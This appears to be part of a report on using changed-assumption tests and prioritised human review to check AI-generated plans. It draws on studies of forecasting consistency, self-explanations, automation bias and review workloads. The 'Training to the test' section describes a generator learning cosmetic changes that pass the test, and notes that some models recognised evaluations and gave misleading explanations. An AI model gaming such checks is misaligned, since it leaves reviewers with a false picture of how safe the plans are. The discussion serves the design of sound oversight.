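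### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) studied whether consistency checks can predict forecasting accuracy. They tested several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 questions based on news articles. The events all happened after the models' training data ended but before the study.

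One of their measures of inconsistency is the profit that somebody could make for certain by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning. A trader sells the forecaster two bets at 60 cents each, and each bet pays a dollar if its candidate wins. The trader receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so makes at least 20 cents whoever wins. (The study uses a more complicated market, but the principle is the same.)

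The accuracy measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the next table, a correlation near 1 means the less consistent models were also less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
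|---|---|---|
| Conditional: *P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)* | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" is no more likely than A or B alone, and no less likely than *P(A) + P(B) − 1* | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Rewording, the closest equivalent of a control change, was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions, while the conditional check was a good guide on both sets. This may be because a forecaster can pass the rewording check with no knowledge of the world, by always answering 50 per cent, while the conditional check requires three different forecasts to be consistent with one another.

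Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation exists because better models do better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. A second measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. These correlations compare forecasters over hundreds of questions, so they help little in judging a single plan.

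Later work found progress but the same basic limitation. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model that became more consistent on most of these checks after reinforcement learning, training that rewards good answers. Violations of the "A and B" check fell by 75 per cent, but the model got worse at making the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent.

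In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 still makes forecasts that contradict each other, even with web search. They compared several ways of repairing its forecasts on 1,587 questions.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Violations: chances that should add up to 1 | Violations: chances in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model trained to reconcile related forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
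| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| A language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last row is the plainest evidence that consistency and accuracy can come apart. That method removed every contradiction and made the forecasts worse.

An example from Yuan and colleagues shows why removing a contradiction may not help. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote, and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. This is impossible, because anyone who wins by 5 per cent also wins by 1 per cent. The nearest consistent answer is 45 per cent for both. If the true chances are 50 and 40 per cent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was right and the repair has spoiled it. (The total squared error still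 falls in this case, from 0.04 to 0.025, but that is little comfort to somebody who needed only the first forecast.)

The trained model did best partly because it could read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. If two plans conflict, for example on the cost of the phone service, a reviewer should likewise read the reasons for both before deciding which is wrong.

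### Asking the generator instead

Asking the generator "What would you change if the power failed on day two?" is much quicker than running the test, but a sensible answer doesn't show that it would make those changes in a plan. The question singles out the power cut, which is one sentence among many in the altered brief. A generator could list home visits in its answer and still leave them out when it writes a plan from the whole brief.

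*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether models know what would change their own answers. Each of seven open models answered a question, revised the question so that its own answer would become a given target, and then answered the revised question in a fresh session. One problem concerned a box that starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans and reaches 16 pounds after several additions. To reach a target of 25, one model raised the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

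The models hit their own targets only 0 to 13 per cent of the time on school mathematics problems, but 42 to 99 per cent of the time when judging the mood of film reviews. The results also depended on whether the models could still see the earlier conversation. When it was visible, one model's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0 to 86 per cent, probably because the model could read the target. A reviewer who asks about the power cut and requests the new plan in the same session could get a similarly inflated result.

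Models also have trouble finding the smallest change that would alter their answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that models usually changed much more than necessary, but when asked for minimal edits, they typically made ones too small to alter their answers. The models in these studies and in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gave short answers, so none of these results measure how well a generator can predict its own plans.

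You can also ask the generator why it wrote the plan as it did, and use the explanation to predict what it would do in other cases. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this with 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered question, first without an explanation from the model and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain of about 14 correct predictions in 700, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

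The altered questions most like target changes reversed an assumption in the original question. On these, participants correctly predicted the model's answers 36 per cent of the time without explanations and 40 per cent with them, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some participants noted that the explanation covered other matters and didn't indicate what the model would do under the new condition.

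The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two facts. Other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the tested model's explanation of its first answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

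*(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*.

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations carried useful information, but most of it didn't depend on self-knowledge. The GPT-5 models' explanations of their own answers scored 0.36, and explanations of the same answers by models from other families scored 0.32.

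Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The two studies of explanations differ in who made the predictions. Hong and Roth used both people and language models as predictors, and the explanations helped the models far more than the people. Explanations will therefore probably help a human reviewer less than the scores in the larger study suggest, and make the reviewer more confident than that help justifies.

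Asking the generator is still an easy way to get predictions. The reviewer can ask it about the power cut in one session and run the altered brief in another. If the generator lists home visits when asked but omits them from its plans, it has the necessary knowledge but doesn't apply it when it plans.

### Training to the test

If changed-assumption tests became a standard way to compare generators, developers might train on them. A generator could then learn to produce differences that are easy to see. In the power cut example, its plan might open with a page headed "Adjustments for the power cut" but still rely on phone calls.

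Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a plan generator on such tests, but the forecasting studies show that improvement on one check can fail to extend to others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those of the rewording rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers until nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them on a chosen check. It improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. They warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on the consistency measure without forecasting any better.

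The design of the test makes this harder for a plan generator. In a fresh session, the generator receives one brief and can't compare it with the original, so it can't tell which sentence the reviewer changed. To look responsive, it would have to tie every plan visibly to every assumption. The easy way is to repeat each assumption in its own paragraph, but that is a cosmetic change and doesn't meet a prediction such as "from day two, staff visit the addresses on the register". A generator can meet that prediction only by including the visits, which is what the city wanted. It could still learn to add the sentence without assigning any staff, so the prediction should also cover staff hours and costs. If it learns to rewrite everything after any edit, the control changes will reveal this.

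These defences are weaker when the changes are predictable. Audience, budget and power cuts are obvious choices, and a generator could learn good responses to all three without getting better at using unusual facts. One remedy is to keep inventing new tests. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) describes a system that takes the ten questions out of 100 on which a forecaster was least consistent and has another model write similar ones. It continues until it has 30 questions that reveal serious contradictions.

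A reviewer can get a similar effect from local knowledge. For example, the altered brief might add that a bridge is closed until September, which cuts one district off from the nearest library. A developer is unlikely to have trained a model on that change, and the plan needs to respond to it in a specific way. The change also looks like an ordinary fact about a city, which may matter because Mayne, Kang and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised an evaluation. A brief about libraries with glass roofs is more likely to look like a test.

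## Deciding what to read when not everything can be read

A reviewer with one heat-wave plan and a free afternoon can test the plan and read all of it. With hundreds of plans and a few days, the reviewer has to choose which to read and can use test results to help decide.

### More documents than reading time

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on human review as

*V × L ≤ C*,

where *V* is the number of documents that arrive in a given period, *L* is the time a person needs to review one properly, and *C* is the total time that reviewers have. When the left side is larger, some documents go unread or all of them get less attention. Rules such as the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, assume that those people have enough time.

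Naito cites figures from fields where anyone can submit work. Researchers who adopted language models increased their preprint output by 23.7 to 89.3 per cent, depending on their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites evidence that the quality of review falls when time is short. After a promotion that leaves them fewer hours per application, patent examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

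Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito hasn't fitted this model to data, and the model covers fields where outsiders decide how much to submit. A city that orders its own plans can order fewer, but a regional government that needs a separate plan for every town may not be able to.

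Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, calculate how a rational reviewer responds to a growing queue. The reviewer glances at an AI draft and estimates the probability *π* that it contains an error. An error that gets through costs *K*. An hour of checking costs *θ*, because everything else in the queue has to wait. After *r* hours of checking, the probability of a remaining error is *πe^(−κr)*, where *κ* measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. The reviewer chooses *r* to minimise the total cost,

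*Kπe^(−κr) + θr*.

At the start, checking reduces the expected damage by *κKπ* per hour and costs *θ* per hour. It is therefore worthwhile only if

*π > θ / (κK)*.

A longer queue raises *θ*, so the reviewer lets riskier drafts through unchecked. In one illustration, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold for checking from 10.6 to 32.9 per cent. The reviewer then does less checking per draft, even though more drafts need it. Under the paper's formula, a draft with a 20 per cent chance of an error gets about 19 minutes of checking before the change and none after it.

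This derivation uses chosen numbers, so it doesn't show how real reviewers behave. But it suggests that a changed-assumption test could help reviewers estimate *π*. Their decision depends on *π*, and a glance at a well-written plan is a poor way to estimate it.

### People reviewing AI-written plans

People also miss errors in plans they do read. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept the output of an automated system without checking it enough.

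*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks. The assistant, based on the now very old GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan and then carried it out. The four groups of participants differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the assistant as it carried the plan out. Three of the six plans had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result.

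The table covers the two groups that couldn't edit the plans. The second figure in each pair is for the group that could correct the assistant later.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results when nobody could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89%, 80% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79%, 89% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90%, 97% | 44% |
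| Set an alarm | Correct | 94%, 97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87%, 84% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81%, 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the flawed plan for the credit card bill usually worked. The currency task is the clearest failure, because its plan never worked and at least 80 per cent of people trusted it. However, its flaw was rather technical, since the plan put two transactions into one step and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, but people don't look for that kind of mistake in a plan.

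Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. Editing slightly improved the currency plan, from an average of 2.0 out of 5 to 2.3 or 2.4, but made all three correct plans worse on average. Reviewers who edit a plan may miss its faults and introduce new ones.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about a plan make people examine it more critically. In their experiment, 214 people in four groups reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The draft based on each of these plans contained the same error.

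| Group | People | Task before the final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click a button to continue |
| Assumptions | 45 | Pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

Overreliance, meaning accepting a plan or draft that contains a planted error, was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference was fairly small but statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple tests), so the experiment supports the assumptions prompt over the what-if prompt. No other difference in overreliance was significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the assumptions prompt is better than no prompt.

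An appendix makes the results harder to interpret. Its regression, which adjusts for the tasks and for differences between participants, puts accuracy at 33 per cent with the assumptions prompt, 42 with both prompts, 52 with no prompt and 58 with the what-if prompt. This order is the exact reverse of the one in the main results. The regression also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, whereas in the main results they did worse. Both reversals would make sense if the regression had accidentally counted wrong judgments as right, but the paper doesn't explain them.

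The what-if prompt asks people to imagine how a plan would change under a different assumption, while a changed-assumption test has the generator write out the changed plan. In separate interviews with 12 people, some found the imagining tiring, and many used the prompt to double-check the plan's logic instead of working out what the change would lead to. This is a reason to have the generator produce the changed plan, although Ghosh and colleagues didn't test that. People in the main experiment rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, even though the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance, so a city shouldn't judge a review method only by whether its reviewers like it.

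### An AI reviewer with a limited number of checks

A city could also have AI reviewers check its plans. In October 2026, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measured how many mistakes such a reviewer catches when it can check only part of a document. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs. Each had nine figures, namely the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and at most one planted mistake. A *lookup* let the reviewer see one line of a company's official accounts, so nine lookups covered everything. With 25 defective briefs at each level, the reviewer caught

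- 0 per cent with no lookups;
- 32 per cent with one;
- 48 per cent with three;
- 100 per cent with nine.

The first lookup was far more useful than the later ones. With nine lookups, a reader can check one defective brief completely and catch one mistake, or check nine defective briefs once each and catch about 2.9 (9 × 0.32). That favours a quick look at many documents over a full check of a few.

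Skimming every plan would be risky, because a skim could easily miss most omissions. A wrong figure appears in one line and can be checked against the official accounts. But if a heat-wave plan leaves out home visits, there is no wrong line to check, and the reader may need to understand several sections before noticing the gap.

In another experiment, Lijo told the reviewer that only 3 per cent of the briefs contained a mistake, when the true rate was 30 per cent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and mistakes got through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. When it had the true rate, it always checked and no mistakes got through. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference, and mistakes still got through in 17.5 per cent of briefs.

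The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed mistake as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes. At an error rate of 3 per cent, skipping it would lose an average of only 18 minutes (0.03 × 600), so the reviewer made a sensible choice based on a false error rate. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but it suggests that if a test wrongly marks a plan as low-risk, a reviewer who trusts the mark has a good reason not to read the plan.

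### Ranking, pointing and rejecting

Suppose a regional government needs a heat-wave plan for each of 200 towns. For every brief, it fills in the same form with details such as whether the libraries have air conditioning, how old the register is, and how many residents have mobile phones. It then changes the most unusual answer on each town's form to the usual one and has the generator write the plan again.

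In one town, the libraries have no air conditioning, but in the altered brief they do. If the plans from both briefs put the cooling centres in libraries, the generator probably didn't take air conditioning into account. The original plan is then worth reading, because it may send people to hot buildings.

The government can use such results to rank the plans for reading, with the failures first. Ranking doesn't require a firm verdict on any plan. A failed prediction can have an innocent explanation, which the reader will find in the plan. Since a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary reading, the test needs fewer runs than a verdict on a single plan would require.

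The ranking should also account for possible harm. A plan with a 20 per cent chance of a serious mistake in a town with 9,000 isolated residents puts 1,800 people at risk on average (0.2 × 9,000). A plan with a 60 per cent chance in a town with 300 such residents puts 180 at risk, so the first plan should come earlier even though it is less likely to be wrong.

The results can also show the reader which passages failed to change. If the cooling centres stayed in the libraries, the reader can start there and may settle the question in ten minutes instead of 40. But reading this way catches only the kind of mistake the test was designed to find. The same plan might also have too few staff for its phone calls, and somebody who reads only the section on cooling centres won't notice.

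The third use is to screen the generator before anybody reads a plan. The government can try it on ten towns and reject it if it ignores the switched fact in four or more. If a good generator ignores such facts 10 per cent of the time and a poor one 60 per cent, this rule would reject the good generator in about 1 per cent of trials and the poor one in about 95 per cent. Ten towns are therefore enough to spot a very poor generator, but not to distinguish between two that are nearly equal. If the generator fails on only one kind of fact, the government may prefer to keep it and have a person write the affected section.

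### 200 plans and 20 hours

Suppose the government has all 200 plans, and 20 of them are defective. A careful reading takes 40 minutes and always reveals any defect, an optimistic assumption given what He and colleagues found. The readers have 20 hours in total, enough for 30 plans.

If reviewers choose 30 of 200 plans at random, they find three defective ones on average, because one plan in ten is defective. The other 17 defective plans go into use unread.

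A test can improve on this. Its *hit rate* is the share of defective plans that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of sound plans that it flags. With a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, it flags

- 12 of the 20 defective plans (0.6 × 20);
- 18 of the 180 sound plans (0.1 × 180).

That makes exactly 30 flagged plans, so the readers can read them all and find 12 defective ones, four times as many as with random reading. The other eight defective plans are among the 170 that nobody reads.

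The next table shows the results for different values of the two rates. When the test flags more than 30 plans, the readers choose 30 of those at random. When it flags fewer, they read all of them and spend the remaining time on randomly chosen unflagged plans. The last column shows how many of the 20 hours people could spend on the test before reading plans at random would find as many defective ones.

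| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Plans flagged | Defective plans found | Hours the test can take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 36 | 15.0 | 16 |
| 60% | 10% | 30 | 12.0 | 15 |
| 90% | 30% | 72 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 30% | 10% | 24 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 60% | 30% | 66 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 60% | 60% | 120 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 40% | 76 | 1.6 | None |

Even if it took no resources to run, the test would help only if its hit rate were higher than its false alarm rate. When the two are equal, the flagged plans are no more likely to be defective than the rest. In the last row, the test flags a larger share of sound plans than of defective ones, so it is worse than choosing at random. This could happen if the best plans change little because they already allow for several situations, while the poor ones change a lot for no good reason.

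False alarms matter a great deal because so many of the plans are sound. A test that flags 90 per cent of defective plans and 30 per cent of sound ones catches more defects than a test that flags 60 and 10 per cent, but readers find fewer defects with it because they spend most of their time on its 54 false alarms.

The benefit also depends on how common defects are. If only two of the 200 plans were defective, the test with rates of 60 and 10 per cent would raise the expected number found from 0.3 to 1.2, which is four times as many but less than one extra plan. If 100 were defective, the readers would find about 26 with the test instead of 15, but the government should probably replace the generator instead of sorting its plans.

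These rates are invented, and none of the studies described here measured the benefit directly. He et al. and Ghosh et al. gave everyone the same tasks to review, and Lijo limited how much of each brief the reviewer could check. None of the three compared readers who had the results of changed-assumption tests with readers who had the same amount of time but no results.

### The cost of the extra runs

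To test all 200 plans, the government might generate two new plans from each original brief and two from each altered brief. That makes four per town, or 800 in all. A person or a model has to compare the relevant passages, but nobody has to read the new plans in full.

People reading plans at random would have to read about 120 to find 12 defective ones, which would take 80 hours. The test with rates of 60 and 10 per cent therefore saves about 60 hours of reading, minus the time people spend on the test. At 50 cents per plan, the 800 extra plans cost $400, or less than $7 per hour saved. At the $5 to $15 that Bhardwaj gives for a complex agent run, they would cost $4,000 to $12,000, or about $67 to $200 per hour saved, and hiring another reader could be cheaper. A plan that the generator writes in one go should cost much less than a complex agent run, but a plan from an agent that searches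 the web and uses other software may not.

The time people spend on the test is often the tighter limit. With rates of 60 and 10 per cent, the test can take up to 15 hours before it loses its advantage. That allows 4.5 minutes for each of 200 towns to alter the brief, write the prediction and check the comparison, which is too little time to write a careful prediction.

The test is therefore worth running here only because the briefs come from one form. The government can write one prediction for "no air conditioning in the libraries" and use it for every town where that applies. A script can change the answer on the form, and a language model can check where the cooling centres are. If every brief needed its own prediction, the readers would do better to skip the test and spend the time reading.

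The government can reduce the cost by testing in two stages. It first generates one plan from each altered brief, which takes 200 runs, and compares each with the existing plan. It then does further runs only for the towns where the relevant passage stayed the same. With a single run, however, the passage may change by chance and hide a defect, which lowers the hit rate.

### Why some unflagged plans need a reader

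If the readers spend all 20 hours on flagged plans, they learn that 12 of 30 were defective, but nothing about the other 170. Those might contain 8 defective plans or 80. The readers can't estimate the test's hit rate either, because they don't know how many defective plans it missed.

The test also can't detect some kinds of defects. Switching the fact about air conditioning won't reveal a phone number that is wrong in both plans, or costs that don't add up. If half the defects are of this kind, a test that catches all the others with no false alarms still has a hit rate of 50 per cent.

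The readers should therefore set aside some time for unflagged plans and choose them with random numbers. They may find more defects by choosing plans that look suspicious, but they won't learn how common defects are in the rest. Suppose they read 25 flagged plans and five unflagged ones. On average they find 10 defective plans in the first group and about 0.2 in the second, which is nearly two fewer in total than the 12 they would find by reading 30 flagged plans.

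Five readings reveal little by themselves. With eight defective plans among the 170, there is a 78 per cent chance that all five are sound. Lijo uses a standard formula for how much a series of clean checks can prove. After *k* randomly chosen documents without a defect, one can be 95 per cent confident that the defect rate is no higher than

*1 − 0.05^(1/k)*.

The limit is 45 per cent for five clean plans, 9.5 per cent for 30, and just under 5 per cent for 60. The sample becomes useful over several rounds of planning. If the government does this 12 times with the same generator and similar briefs, it will have read 60 unflagged plans. At the rate in the example, about three of them would be defective, which gives a rough estimate of what the test misses. The count starts again with each new version of the generator.

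The readers also shouldn't know which plans the test flagged, at least on the first reading. A missing flag could make them less careful, as the false error rate did with Lijo's reviewer, and the sample would then make the unflagged plans look better than they are. This conflicts with pointing readers to the suspicious passages, but the government can show them the test result after they have read and judged the whole plan. That takes longer than starting at the right passage, so it may be worth doing only for the random sample and an equal number of flagged plans mixed in with it.
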